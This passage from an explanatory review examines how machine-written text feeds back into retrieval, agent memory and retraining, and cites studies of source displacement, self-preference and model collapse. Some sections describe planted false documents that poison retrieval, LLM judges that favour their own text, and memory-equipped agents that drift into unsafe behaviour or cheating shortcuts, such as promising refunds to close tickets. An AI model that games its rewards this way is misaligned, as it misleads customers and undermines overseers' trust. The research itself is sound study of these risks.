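Another appendix reports a test in which the first documents were deliberately false. GPT-3.5 invented a wrong answer to each question, and the five models wrote documents supporting it, which replaced the ones from step 2. The false documents took 49% to 74% of the top five places with the three dense retrievers, and 18% to 47% with BM25. The system corrected itself a little over the following rounds, but on NQ and PopQA it gave the planted answers more often than the correct ones. This single batch of false documents kept its influence to the end because the system then produced its own supporting evidence.

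Chen and colleagues also tried two filters on the search results, which slowed the displacement of human text but did not stop it. With a detector that removed apparently machine-written documents, human text still made up more than 30% of the top five results on NQ after ten rounds. But the detector also removed useful documents, and on TriviaQA exact match fell by over 14%. The other filter removed results that repeated too much of each other's wording. It preserved or improved answer accuracy but saved little of the human text.

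### When accuracy holds and when it falls

Yu and colleagues measured the displacement at separate stages, using newer models. They took 1,000 questions from MS MARCO and collected ten web pages for each from a Google search. GPT-5-nano, a small, cheap model, then wrote articles in the style of a content farm, each combining several of the original pages and including their distinctive keywords. They added one article per question at a time, up to 20, and tracked the share of machine-written text in the pool of available pages, in the top ten results (exposure), and among the pages the answering model cited.

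| Machine share of pool | Ranker | Exposure | Citations | Answer accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | BM25 | 0% | 0% | 68.2% |
| 0% | Language model | 0% | 0% | 68.4% |
| 33% | BM25 | 43% | 56% | 69.5% |
| 33% | Language model | 45% | 53% | 70.2% |
| 50% | BM25 | 68% | 77% | 69.1% |
| 50% | Language model | 76% | 79% | 70.9% |
| 67% | BM25 | 81% | 87% | 67.7% |
| 67% | Language model | 80% | 82% | 70.2% |

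If content had no effect on ranking, the machine text's exposure would equal its share of the pool. Its exposure was higher with both rankers, so both amplified it. BM25 had favoured human text in the experiment by Dai and colleagues, but it amplified machine text here, presumably because the articles were full of matching keywords. Accuracy stayed steady because the articles were correct more often than the pages they displaced (67% compared with 52%, as judged by a stronger model).

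Yu and colleagues then repeated the test with harmful pages. GPT-5-nano drafted an article without seeing the original pages, and another step replaced facts in it with plausible false ones. With BM25, the false pages took 24% of the top ten places when they made up half the pool, and 19%, the figure given earlier, when they made up two thirds. With the language model as ranker, they took less than 0.1%. The answering model hardly ever cited them, but accuracy with BM25 still fell from 68.2% to 65.6%. The test used 1,000 questions, so chance may explain part of a drop this small.

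The harmful pages may have ranked low only because they matched the questions less well, so the comparison doesn't quite establish Yu and colleagues' claim that the language-model ranker detected low-quality pages. GPT-5-nano wrote the harmful pages without the original pages or their keywords, so they differed from the content-farm articles in more than their facts. A false page carefully fitted to the question, like the refund article, would be a harder test.

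*LLM-Generated Text May Harm Your Retrieval!* (Huang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) did find a clear fall in accuracy. The paper is mainly about training detectors of machine text, but it includes an unfiltered loop for comparison. The loop used the same four question sets as Chen and colleagues, three more recent models, and BM25 followed by a reranker. Each new document came from one of four methods chosen at random: answering from memory, answering with retrieved passages, rewriting a retrieved passage, or rewriting one with the question in view. Between the first round and the tenth, human text fell from 100% to 16.3% of the top 20 results, and exact match fell from 64.4% to 60.4%. Exact match fell on all four question sets. A stricter measure, in which a stronger model checked that the answer supported the correct solution, fell from 44.5% to 40.9%.

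| Experiment | What entered the corpus | Machine share of results at the end | Answer accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chen and colleagues | Answers from memory, then answers with retrieved text | Over 90% of top 50 | About level |
| Yu and colleagues, content farm, BM25 | Articles combining existing pages | 81% of top 10 | 68.2% to 67.7% |
| Yu and colleagues, harmful pages, BM25 | Articles with altered facts | 19% of top 10 | 68.2% to 65.6% |
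| Huang and colleagues, no filter | Mixture of answers and rewrites | 84% of top 20 | 64.4% to 60.4% |

The quality of the added text explains a good part of the difference. Yu and colleagues' content-farm articles were more often correct than the pages they replaced, and each was written directly from original pages. No answer went back into the pool, so errors couldn't build up from one generation to the next. When Huang and colleagues ran their loop with one writing method at a time, text that stayed close to its source did the least harm. Relative to its starting value, exact match fell by 9.4% with answers from memory, 8.3% with answers based on retrieved passages, 6.6% with rewrites aimed at the question, and 3.6% with plain rewrites.

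This doesn't explain why accuracy held steady for Chen and colleagues, who used the two methods that did the most harm. Part of the reason may be that their steady period begins after the first batch of documents, when machine text already held most of the top places for nearly all the dense retrievers and rerankers. That batch had lowered answer accuracy on NQ and PopQA for the retrievers other than BM25. The later experiment starts from purely human text, which still made up 57% of the top 20 in round five, so its figures include the harm from gradually losing human evidence.

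However, this account does not fully explain why the first batch improved answers on TriviaQA in Chen and colleagues' simulation, while exact match on the same set fell from 78.0% to 73.7% in the newer one. The models, the retrievers and the number of documents added per round also differed, and neither team varied them one at a time to see which mattered. The safest reading is that displacement of human text is robust, since it occurred with every kind of retriever these teams tried, but its effect on accuracy depends on whether the new text is better or worse than what it displaces.

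Steady accuracy is therefore a poor reason for a company to be confident. Accuracy can hold steady when the corpus has improved, but also when wrong answers have become permanent and the documents that could correct them are no longer retrieved.

### How much of the web is machine-written

Pew Research Center's *How Much of the Internet Is Written With AI?* (2026) found signs of AI writing or substantial AI editing on one in ten pages in a random sample of 10,000 web pages from July 2026. The Next Web's *Pew says 10% of the web now shows signs of AI authorship* (2026) gives the share as about 10% for .com addresses and roughly 1% for .edu and .gov.

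Among pages dated after ChatGPT's launch in November 2022, 35% showed signs of AI authorship, according to Search Engine Journal's *1 In 10 Webpages Shows Signs Of AI Authorship, Pew Reports* (2026). This is closer to the share of new text that is machine-written than the figure for all pages is, since most of the web is older than the models. But only 10% to 15% of pages carry a date in their code, and Pew Research Center warns that they aren't a random selection. News sites and blogs are probably more likely to date their pages than shops or local clubs.

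Pew's figure of 10% is less than half the 24% that Visokay and colleagues estimated for August 2026. Both figures include AI-edited pages, so the gap probably comes from differences in sampling and detection. Detectors wrongly flag some human-written pages and miss some machine-written ones, and a modest change in a detector's threshold can shift an estimate by several percentage points.

The passages a chatbot retrieves for a particular question depend on how much has been written on that exact point, and by whom, so even an exact figure for machine-written text across the whole web would be little help in predicting them. The corpus in Huang and colleagues' experiment held about 21 million Wikipedia passages. By the last round the loop had added some 22,000 machine-written ones, about 0.1% of the total, and they filled 84% of the top 20 results because every one of them had been produced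 for a question on the test.

Machine-written text is therefore most likely to mislead retrieval on questions about which people have written little. In the extreme case, there is no true document to displace. News reports in 2026 described chatbots that had presented an invented disease as real. Until somebody publishes a correction that uses the disease's name, a search for that name can find only pages that trace back to the invention, no matter how good the retriever is or how much of the rest of the web people wrote.

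## Generation: why a model relies on text it wrote earlier

Retrieval determines which passages enter the prompt, and the model then writes an answer from them. Suppose the headphone company improves its retriever, so that a question about refunds brings up both the refund policy (14 days) and the assistant's own help article (30 days). If the two passages had equal influence, the model would be wrong about half the time. Experiments suggest that a passage the model wrote often has far more influence than the other, but they don't show whether this is because the same model wrote it or because it fits the question so well.

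### One article among ten

Druck and Smith, whose list of Twitch streamers froze within five rounds, ran the most extensive test, with 1,528 simulations on 1,019 questions and models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. Each simulation began with web pages that ChatGPT or Google's AI Overviews had cited for the question. In every round, the model answered the question ten times from the references in its prompt. It then expanded one or more of those answers into online articles, with an instruction not to change the answer. There were three versions:

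- **Replace All:** new self-authored articles replace every reference after each round, for 10 rounds.
- **Replace One:** one article replaces one original reference per round, for 20 rounds, so no originals remain after the tenth.
- **Search:** one article per round joins a pool that keeps all the originals, and a retriever picks the ten best-matching chunks of text for the next prompt, for 30 rounds.

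Search is the most realistic version because the articles have to compete with the originals for a place in the prompt. The other two versions assume that the retriever finds the articles.

When a question asks for a list of named things, such as restaurants or products, Druck and Smith call it collapsed if all ten answers name exactly the same things. For other questions, such as how to improve one's personal branding, they had GPT-5.2 compare ten pairs of answers, and they call the question collapsed if the two answers in every pair say essentially the same thing. By these definitions, 79.6% of the simulations ended in collapse.

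| Simulation | Model | List questions collapsed, start to end | Other questions collapsed, start to end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Replace All | GPT-5.2 Chat | 3% to 88% | 30% to 91% |
| Replace One | GPT-5.2 Chat | 3% to 88% | 21% to 95% |
| Replace One | Gemini 3 Pro | 3% to 80% | 7% to 69% |
| Replace One | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 2% to 92% | 11% to 98% |
| Search | GPT-5.2 Chat | 2% to 77% | 32% to 75% |
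| Search, larger run | GPT-5.2 | 7% to 74% | 8% to 83% |

When Druck and Smith added no self-authored articles, the answers kept their usual variety, so repetition alone doesn't cause the collapse.

The speed of collapse is more surprising than the final rates. In the second round of Replace One, the model had written only one of the five to ten references in the prompt, yet 22.8% of the list questions had already collapsed. Replacing every reference at once raised that figure only to 28.7%.

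### Why the answers cite the article

Druck and Smith looked for the cause in that second round, where one self-authored article competes with the original pages. The article had a citation rate of 38.9%, compared with 9.4% for originals that a detector classed as AI-generated and 7.4% for human-written ones. (By coincidence, the share of AI-generated or mixed references in ChatGPT's answers in January 2026 was also 38.9%.)

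Differences in quality explain only part of the higher citation rate for self-authored articles. GPT-5.2 scored every reference from 1 to 5 on eight qualities. The self-authored articles scored 1.23 points higher for answering the question directly and 0.78 higher for relevance, but no higher for accuracy. Among references with full marks for directness, relevance and organisation, the self-authored ones still had a citation rate of 38.2%, against 13.3% for the originals. The initial gap between self-authored articles and human-written pages was about 31 percentage points, and a regression that controlled for all eight scores still attributed 26 points to self-authorship. It found no additional effect from AI authorship in itself.

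The relevance scores may not capture everything that makes the article useful, though, since two references that both get a 5 can still differ. The model wrote the article from an answer based on the other references, so the article combines their content and can support almost any sentence of the next answer, while each original can support only a few. A human editor's digest of the same pages might be cited as often, but the experiment didn't include one.

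Citations are an imperfect measure of influence, but treating them as one shows how unusual the speed is. Take a streamer who appears in half the answers, and so has an even chance of appearing in the article. If the article supplies 39% of the next answers and the rest keep the old proportions, the streamer's share becomes

$$0.39\times 1+0.61\times 0.5\approx 70\%$$

if the article names the streamer, and about 30% if it doesn't. With a weight of *w* for the article, the variance of this change is *w*²*p*(1 − *p*), the same as for the reweighted die with 1/*w*² rolls. An article with a tenth of the influence would correspond to 100 rolls per round, and one with 39% corresponds to fewer than seven, so the random drift is about 15 times as fast.

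Even this drift is too slow to explain why more than a fifth of the questions went from varying lists to ten identical ones by the second round. With a share of 70%, the streamer would appear in all ten answers only about 3% of the time, and most lists contain several names that vary, which makes ten identical lists even less likely. For many of these questions, the model probably copied the article's whole list.

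Another of Druck and Smith's measurements supports this. Across all the models, a name generally appeared in more answers than references, and the number of answers levelled off once about five of the ten references contained it. The model exaggerates majorities, much as the image classifier did when it tagged every woman as a nurse. The names that first get a majority do so by chance. Even among names that appeared in all ten answers at the start, 7% to 10% had disappeared by the end, including the game *Half-Life* in a simulation about the best video games of all time. Questions whose first answers named many different things were somewhat less likely to collapse.

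### Self-preference or a good fit

Druck and Smith suspect that the cause is self-preference, the tendency of a language model to favour its own text over text by people or other models. Panickssery, Bowman and Feng studied this tendency with news summaries in *LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations* (2024). GPT-4, GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 each summarised articles, then picked the better of two summaries, one of them its own. All three favoured their own summaries, most strongly over human ones. GPT-4 could also tell its own summaries from others 73.5% of the time.

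To test whether models prefer their own summaries because they recognise them, they fine-tuned GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 to recognise their own summaries better. The preference grew in proportion to recognition. They also swapped the labels that told the model who had written each summary. The two GPT models then favoured whichever summary carried their own name on one set of articles, but the labels made no clear difference on the other set. These results suggest but don't prove that recognition matters. "Recognition" here doesn't imply self-awareness, and a model can favour its own text without being able to identify it.

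A model that writes better answers than its rivals ought to pick its own more often, so a raw count of its choices exaggerates the bias. *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* (2026) separates the two effects:

$$\text{bias}=(1-a)\,u-a\,(1-r)$$

Here *a* is the share of pairs in which the model's own answer is better, *r* is how often the model picks its own answer in those pairs, and *u* is how often it picks its own answer when that answer is worse. If a model's answers are better in 60% of pairs, and it picks them in 90% of those pairs and 30% of the others, it picks its own answer in 66% of all pairs. Most of this apparently strong preference is deserved, since the model picks its own answer when it is better in 54% of all pairs and when it is worse in 12%. In another 6%, the model rejects its own better answer, so the net bias is 12 − 6 = 6 percentage points.

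Even *u* includes ordinary mistakes, because a judge that can't tell which of two answers is right will sometimes pick its own by chance. Roytburg and colleagues attribute about 90% of measured self-preference to this uncertainty in *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* (2026). *Beyond the Surface* (2025) proposes comparing the model's scores for its own answers with independent "gold" judgments of their quality. Druck and Smith had no such standard, since nobody can say for certain who the best streamers are. Their quality scores came from GPT-5.2, the model they were testing for bias. They chose it because they wanted to know how highly the model rated the references it cites, but its ratings don't establish whether the articles deserved their citations.

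The experiment closest to the refund problem found little self-preference. In *LLMs are Biased Evaluators But Not Biased for Retrieval Augmented Generation*, Chen, Jin and colleagues (2024) gave GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 pairs of passages and asked a question that both passages answered. One passage was written by a human and the other was a model's paraphrase of it, so only the wording differed. The models chose their own paraphrases about as often as the human originals, though Llama 2 leaned towards the human ones. But when GPT-3.5 wrote a passage from scratch to answer the question, it chose that passage 86% of the time on one question set and 75% on the other. Llama 2 showed no consistent preference for passages it had written from scratch. The 86% and 75% figures come from samples of only 100 passages.

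For GPT-3.5, a passage's fit to the question mattered much more than its wording. Druck and Smith's articles had both advantages, because the same model had written them for the exact question it would answer next. Their controls for relevance and directness suggest that fit isn't the whole explanation, while the paraphrase test suggests that wording alone has little effect. The model may also rely on the article because it agrees with the answer the model would have given anyway. Druck and Smith propose two experiments that could help separate these causes. One would add an article that the model wrote but that gives a different answer, and the other would test whether a model also cites another model's articles too often.

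The best way to break the loop depends on which explanation is right. If the model favours its own style, the headphone company could use one vendor's model to write help articles and another's to answer customers. This would barely help if the model instead favours passages that fit the question, because any model would write an article that fits. In that case, the company would do better to rewrite its refund policy to answer customers' questions as directly as the article does.

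Chen, Jin and colleagues also had GPT-3.5 choose between a true human passage and its own false one. It relied on the true one about 70% of the time, and they concluded that a passage's accuracy matters more to the model than who wrote it. But part of this success came from what the model already knew. On questions that GPT-3.5 had failed in all five attempts without any passages, it chose the true passage over a false one only 59% of the time. A question about a company's refund period is similar, because the model can't answer it from memory. Current models reason better about conflicting sources and may notice that one passage is an official policy, but they can't check the number from either passage.

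### Fewer answers, not necessarily worse ones

Druck and Smith's simulations found a collapse rate of 79.6% on questions that can reasonably have varied answers. They left out factual questions because these should produce the same answer every time. For the refund question, collapse onto 14 days would be a success. The rate therefore doesn't mean that four in five chatbot answers are about to become uniform, let alone wrong. Even the collapsed list of streamers may be as defensible as any of the ten lists before it. The harm is that readers see only one of many reasonable answers, selected by chance.

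The simulations also never add new human articles to the pool, which is the main thing that could counteract the loop. They therefore correspond to the case in Taori and Hashimoto's theorem where the bias has no upper bound. On the real web, people keep writing about streamers, and the streamers change. The prompt also told the model to use the references it was given, and commercial chatbots may filter out near-duplicates in ways the simulations did not. Graphite, the firm behind the work, has an interest in the topic too. *AI Search Collapse* presents the results to a wider audience, and the questions came partly from Graphite's own tool for tracking prompts. That is a reason to want a replication, which Druck and Smith have made easier by publishing their raw data.

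The high share of AI-generated references in ChatGPT's answers also doesn't show that this collapse is under way. Those pages could come from any model, and AI-generated pages by unknown authors had almost no citation advantage in the experiment. But the detector misses model answers that people put into their own words. For example, a journalist who asks ChatGPT for the best films of all time and writes up the list herself produces a human-written page that contains the model's answer.

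Wright, Masud and colleagues (2025), in *What and Whose Knowledge?*, measured how varied chatbots' information is at present. The team, led from the University of Copenhagen, asked 27 models about 155 topics, from nuclear weapons to K-pop, using 200 differently worded requests for each. They split the 1.7 million responses into 70 million individual claims and grouped claims that meant the same thing. Their measure of variety comes from ecology, where it describes the mix of species in a habitat:

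$$D=\exp\Big(-\sum_i p_i\ln p_i\Big)$$

where *p<sub>i</sub>* is the share of all claims that belong to group *i*. Ten equally common claims give a *D* of 10. If one of the ten makes up 91% of what a model says and the others 1% each, *D* falls to about 1.6, so rare claims count for something but not for much.

Every model scored below a plain Google search. The search results, up to 40 pages per topic, had an average *D* of 3,110, compared with 2,621 for GPT-5, the most varied model. Search was therefore at least 18.7% more varied than every model. The University of Copenhagen's *AI chatbots give us a narrow slice of knowledge* (2026) reversed the comparison and described GPT-5 as 18.7% less varied than Google, but by the same figures it was about 16% less varied.

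The study found little evidence that a collapse has already begun. Variety had grown from one generation to the next in most model families since late 2022, with some of the largest gains in the newest models. Adding retrieved web passages also increased variety, raising a model's *D* by about 657 from an average of 940. The gain was larger for countries whose search results were more varied. Surprisingly, larger models were less varied than smaller ones.

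The result about retrieval matters most for feedback loops because retrieved pages currently supply variety that the model's weights don't. In Druck and Smith's simulations, the model's own articles gradually replaced those pages, and the variety disappeared. Wright and colleagues also warn that the benefit may depend on the retrieved sources staying human-written. However, their study looks at a single point in time and doesn't test what happens when a model's answers go back into its sources.

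### Agents that imitate their own records

Unlike the web, an agent's memory may contain little except text the agent wrote itself. The records of similar past tasks go into the prompt as worked examples, which the model tends to imitate, a behavior Xiong and colleagues call experience-following. In their tests, the more closely a new task resembled a retrieved one, the more closely the agent's actions resembled the old actions. This doesn't require self-preference, because the agent has few examples from other sources to imitate.

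They measured the consequences in a driving agent that plans a car's path using one past record as its example. The agent succeeded in 40.5% of cases with a fixed memory of 180 examples from the training data, 32.5% when it stored every run, and 50.9% when it stored only runs that came close to the correct path. To isolate the effect of stored errors, they repeated each test with the same retrieved records but replaced the agent's own path with the correct one. The gap between the two versions widened over time when the agent stored every run and narrowed when it stored only good ones. Because the versions differed only in the paths in the retrieved records, the widening gap shows that the agent's own errors were accumulating.

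How well selective storage works depends on the judge that selects. When a language model decided what to store, without access to the right answers, the driving agent's success rate was 37.0%, worse than with the fixed memory. The agent that answers questions about health records did improve, from 16.9% to 31.4%.

Whether deleting records helps also depends on the judge. When Xiong and colleagues used the right answers to identify and remove records that had repeatedly led to poor results, the health-records agent's accuracy rose by about four points. When they also considered how rarely a record was used, the agent did as well with 248 records as with 784. But when a language model judged the results, deletion lowered the network-attack agent's accuracy from 60.7% to 53.1%, because some of the deleted records were useful. Most of these experiments used GPT-4o-mini, a small model from 2024.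 A current model would probably make fewer errors and judge them better, but it would still have to do so without the right answers.

Stored rules can do more damage than stored records because a rule applies to many tasks. In *More Memory, Worse Agents*, Wang and colleagues compared agents that all inferred rules from earlier runs to help with the task at hand. Some stored the rules for later use, and others threw them away after the task and kept only the records of what had happened. After ten rounds, the agents completed these shares of new tasks:

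| Model | Tasks | Rules thrown away | Rules stored |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 4 Scout | Household chores in a text-based world | 54.7% | 26.7% |
| Llama 4 Scout | Online shopping | 46.3% | 34.0% |
| Qwen3-Coder-Next | Household chores in a text-based world | 96.0% | 92.7% |
| Qwen3-Coder-Next | Online shopping | 54.0% | 47.3% |

With stored rules, Llama 4 Scout did no better at the household chores than a standard agent with no memory of earlier tasks, which completed 29.3% of them. An agent that discards its rules after each task has to infer them again from the records while considering the current task, so a bad rule can directly misguide only one task. But the agent can still infer the same bad rule again from the record of that task. The comparison therefore shows that storing rules hurt in these four settings, but not how much of the harm came from errors that led the agent to repeat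 them.

Cleaning up the rules did not reliably help. AutoRefine, an agent that maintains its stored rules, did better than a plain memory of rules in one of six comparisons and worse in four. AutoRefine also differs from the plain memory in other ways, so better maintenance might still work.

Errors can also enter when an agent summarizes its notes to save space. Many agents do this periodically, and each summary becomes the source for the next. *Governing Evolving Memory in LLM Agents* (2026) illustrates how a user's mild preference can become stronger with each rewriting, until the agent does something the user never wanted. The paper doesn't measure how often this happens. At the headphone company, "would rather not get phone calls" could turn into "never phone this customer", and the customer would miss the call about a dangerous battery. Keeping the customer's original words next to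 the summary would let the agent check them.

Accumulated experience can change an agent's behaviour as well as its accuracy. *Your Agent May Misevolve* (2025) gave several language models a memory of past successes and failures. None of them behaved unsafely in the test without the memory, but they sometimes did with it. Some also took shortcuts that had coincided with past success. In a customer-service scenario the change was abrupt, which suggests that a single incident in memory can trigger it.

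*TAME* (2026) describes the shortcuts mathematically. If an agent keeps every strategy that scored well, including those that did so by cheating, the cheating strategies take up a growing share of its memory, and the retriever returns them more often. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2026) tests for the same problem in agents that store runs with good feedback. The headphone company's assistant might find that promising a refund closes tickets quickly, store those conversations as successes, and then promise refunds more freely. Agents also imitate the tone of what they retrieve, so an agent that retrieves its own hostile posts could become more hostile.

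These changes aren't always large. *Do Self-Evolving Agents Forget?* (2026) looked at whether new memories push out useful old ones and make agents worse at tasks they had mastered. The average loss was 2.3%, and it fell to 0.7% when the agents protected memories with a good record.

### Several models, one store

Using several models might seem to protect against these problems, since different models make different mistakes. In *LLM Web Dynamics*, Wang, Pang and colleagues (2025) tested what happens when different models write to the same store. They used three small models: Llama 3.1 from a US company, DeepSeek from a Chinese one and Mistral from a French one. The store began with 20 posts about cryptocurrencies: seven positive, seven neutral and six negative. In each round, every model received a random half of the store and wrote 40 one-sentence answers about the future of Bitcoin. One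 answer from each model then went into the store.

After 60 rounds, the store was 90% machine-written, with 180 generated sentences and the 20 original posts. Wang, Pang and colleagues converted the answers into vectors and measured how far apart the three models' average answers were. The combined distance fell from over 20 to about 5. The models gave different views of Bitcoin at the start and nearly the same one by the end. Each model's 40 answers had also become almost identical to one another.

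The experiment covered one question and three small models, so the numbers don't carry over to other systems. But its design rules out two explanations that the larger experiments leave open. The retriever can't have favoured machine-written text, because it picked sentences at random. Self-preference can't be the main cause either, because two thirds of the machine-written sentences each model received came from the other two models. A shared store that filled up with short answers to one question was enough to produce the effect. As in Druck and Smith's simulations, nobody added new human text.

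Self-preference may nevertheless make a shared store worse if it extends to similar models. *Who Judges Matters* (2026) reviews evidence that models used as judges also favour answers from their own family and from models that behave like them. This matters to companies that have one model check another's work. If the headphone company buys a second model to review the assistant's answers, and it retrieves from the same help centre, it will find the article that gives a 30-day refund period. The two models will agree, and the company may mistake their agreement for independent confirmation.

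## Retraining on a model's own text

Deleting a false help article stops a retriever from finding it, but what a model learned from that article in training is harder to remove because it isn't stored in any one place in the weights. The danger in a retraining loop is model collapse, in which the model first loses rare cases and later declines in quality. Published results on collapse range from alarming to reassuring, mostly because research teams differed in what they did with the old data, how much new human data they added, and what they counted as collapse.

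### One cycle and three losses

In each cycle, the model generates text, and the developer collects it, filters it, trains the next model on what remains, and deploys that model. At the headphone company, one cycle takes a month. Generating and training add no knowledge about the world. New knowledge can enter only when people contribute text or when a filter compares the generated text with something outside the model.

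*AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data* (Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues, 2024) gives three reasons why each model differs from the one before. First, samples are finite, so a batch may contain no example of a rare case. Larger samples reduce this loss. Second, models have limited capacity. For example, a single bell curve fitted to the heights of toddlers and adults peaks at a height that hardly anyone has, however many people are measured. On its own, this error occurs only in the first round, since a bell curve can describe its own output perfectly. Third, training is imperfect. The procedure that adjusts the weights favours some solutions over others, even with unlimited data and a large enough model.

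A small example shows how a rare case disappears. Suppose the company has a model write 1,000 practice conversations a month and trains the next month's model only on those. Two of the original 1,000 conversations are about headphones that interfere with a hearing aid. Even if the model copies the proportions in its data exactly, the probability that the next batch contains no such conversation is

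$$(1-0.002)^{1000}\approx 13.5\%$$

The topic is then lost permanently. If the batch contains one such conversation, the chance of losing the topic the following month is 37%. Overall, the chance that the topic has disappeared is 39% after three months and about 75% after a year. The chance after a year is about 5% for a topic that starts with 20 conversations, and a topic that fills half the batch is not at risk. Real language models generalise from similar conversations, so the loss of rare cases is less clear-cut than this.

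### The experiment that started the dispute

Shumailov and colleagues tested the loop on OPT-125m, a small language model from Meta, and wikitext2, a collection of Wikipedia articles. They fine-tuned the model on the articles, which lowered its average perplexity on held-out text from 115 to 34 (lower is better). For every block of 64 tokens in the training set, the model then generated the next 64, which produced an artificial dataset as large as the original. They trained the next model on that dataset, used it to generate another, and repeated the process for up to nine generations.

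The later models predicted real Wikipedia text less well. The article describes the loss as "from 20 to 28 perplexity points", which is hard to reconcile with a starting value of 34. Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, interpret the same results as a rise in perplexity followed by a partial recovery, levelling off at 12.5% to 50% above the first model's. The change was more visible in the generated text. Given a passage about medieval church towers, the first model continued with architecture, though it got facts wrong. The ninth-generation model listed jackrabbits with tails of different colours.

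Over the generations, the models wrote more and more text to which the first model would have given a very high probability, along with some that it would never have produced. A penalty for repeating phrases made the later models worse, doubling their perplexity, so repetition wasn't the cause. When the team kept a random 10% of the original data in every round, performance fell only slightly, although those models also made ten passes through their data instead of five.

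The models generated their text with beam search, the method that increased the number of quotation marks in Taori and Hashimoto's experiment. The OPT-125m experiment therefore combined chance losses with a systematic bias towards common phrases, and it doesn't show how much damage each did.

### Replacing the data or keeping it

In most early experiments, each model's text replaced the data before it. Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues (2024), in *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?*, compared this with keeping all the earlier data. They trained small language models on TinyStories, a collection of simple children's stories. Each model wrote a new collection of the same size, and the next model trained either on that collection alone or on all the collections so far, including the original. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 wrote the original stories, so "real" data here means only data from outside the loop.

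The table shows each model's loss on original stories it had not trained on. Lower is better. A loss of 1.82 is equivalent to choosing among about 6 equally likely tokens, and a loss of 2.91 to choosing among about 18.

| Model | First model | Fourth, all data kept | Fourth, data replaced | Tenth, data replaced |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, 9 million parameters | 1.82 | 1.74 | 2.39 | 2.91 |
| The same, low temperature | 1.82 | 1.75 | 5.82 | 9.85 |
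| Llama 2, 126 million parameters | 1.71 | 1.59 | 2.23 | – |

At a low temperature, a model picks its most probable tokens more often, which introduces a systematic bias into its text. A low temperature made replacing the old data far more harmful, but it made little difference over four rounds when the old data was kept. The models that kept all the data also had more text to train on, which probably explains why their loss fell slightly. But the amount of text doesn't explain the whole gap between the two methods. When the team replaced the data with a larger new collection each round, so that both methods used the same amount of text, the fourth GPT-2 model still had a loss of 2.18.

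Gerstgrasser and colleagues also proved that the two methods differ for linear regression, which fits a straight line, or its equivalent in more dimensions, to noisy points. If the first model's error is *e*, the error after *n* rounds is

$$\text{replaced: } e\cdot n \qquad\qquad \text{kept: } e\left(1+\tfrac14+\tfrac19+\dots+\tfrac1{n^2}\right)<1.65\,e$$

After 100 rounds, the squared error is 100 times the first model's if new data replace the old, and 1.63 times if the old data are kept. It grows so little in the second case because the batch from round *i* makes up only 1/*i* of the data when it is added, so its noise adds only 1/*i*² of the first model's squared error. Ott (2025), in *Context Collapse*, strengthened such results by proving them for practically every individual run, not just on average.

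This proof is compatible with Taori and Hashimoto's theorem because the two results concern different kinds of error. Their theorem sets no limit on bias when no fresh human data arrives, even if all the old data are kept. Random noise has a different direction each round, so its squared contributions add up, and the sum 1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … has a limit. Systematic error has the same direction every round, so the contributions themselves add up, and the sum 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … grows forever, though very slowly. Keeping old data therefore limits random error but only slows the growth of systematic error.

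Rare features can disappear even when no data are discarded. Gerstgrasser and colleagues trained image models on 200,000 photos of faces and kept all the data from every round. The faces generated by later models still varied in major features such as gender, but apparently no longer included glasses and accessories. These models could still reproduce glasses from a photo that contained them, so they had lost only the tendency to generate glasses unprompted.

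### When 1% is too much

A much less reassuring result comes from Dohmatob, Feng and colleagues (2024), in *Strong Model Collapse*. They asked whether a larger training set still helps if a fixed share of it is synthetic, meaning that a model generated it. For linear regression with plenty of data, the error is approximately

$$\text{error}\approx\frac{\sigma^2 d}{n}+p^2c^2$$

*n* is the number of examples, *d* is the number of quantities the model has to learn, σ² is the noise in the labels, *p* is the share of synthetic data, and *c*² measures the systematic error in the synthetic labels. More data shrinks the first term but not the second, so the error levels off above zero. Dohmatob and colleagues call this collapse and say it can occur with as little as 1% synthetic data.

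How much that 1% matters depends on the other quantities. If *d* is 100 and σ² and *c*² are both 1, it adds 0.0001 to the error. The first term doesn't fall to that level until there are a million examples, so in a smaller dataset the effect would be hard to notice. With a synthetic share of 10%, the second term is 0.01, and the first term falls to that level at 10,000 examples. If the synthetic labels are nearly right, *c*² is close to zero and the problem almost disappears.

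In this model, giving the human examples more weight doesn't solve the problem unless the synthetic ones get almost none. The effect was milder in a test with GPT-2 models on children's stories, where moderate shares of synthetic text slowed the improvement from more data. The researchers expected the improvement to stop eventually but did not observe this. When trained only on synthetic text, larger models did better than small ones below about 10 billion tokens and worse above about 30 billion.

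### Eight meanings of collapse

Schaeffer and colleagues read 28 papers on model collapse and found eight definitions of the term. In three, collapse means that average error rises catastrophically, rises without limit, or rises at all. In four, it means that the model's output becomes less varied, loses or blurs together common types, loses rare cases, or includes false ones. In the last, it means that synthetic data changes how much a model gains from additional data.

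Two teams even drew opposite conclusions from the same graph. An image model's error doubled by the fifth round and then levelled off. The team that ran the experiment called this collapse because the error had risen, while Gerstgrasser and colleagues saw no collapse because it had stopped rising. The disagreement is smaller when each definition gets its own answer:

| What counts as collapse | Evidence |
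|---|---|
| Error grows without limit | With replaced data, yes; with kept data, not from random noise alone (Gerstgrasser and colleagues) |
| More data stops helping | Proved for simple models; gains slowed but did not stop in GPT-2 (Dohmatob and colleagues) |
| Rare cases disappear | Likely with replaced data (Shumailov and colleagues) and possible with kept data, as with the glasses |
| False cases appear | Yes, in later generations of OPT-125m (Shumailov and colleagues) |

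Schaeffer and colleagues think a catastrophic decline of future large models is unlikely, because laboratories keep their old data and improve their filters. They still expect models to lose rare cases, and say that the harm often falls on minorities. But their forecast is about large models trained on the web. A company that fine-tunes every month on only the latest tickets is replacing its old data, which is the harmful setting.

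### Starting again or carrying on

A developer can start each round of retraining from the same base model or continue from the previous round's weights. An error from an earlier round can return through the training data in either case, but it can persist in the weights only if the developer continues from them.

Suppose half of the assistant's refund answers wrongly say "30 days", and the company fine-tunes on all of its refund answers each month. Also assume that fine-tuning moves the probability of "30 days" 80% of the way from the starting model's value to that answer's share in the new tickets. If the company continues from last month's weights, the probability stays at 50%, because the old model and the new data agree. If it restarts each month from a base model that never answers "30 days", the probability falls to 40% after one month, 32% after two and 13% after six.

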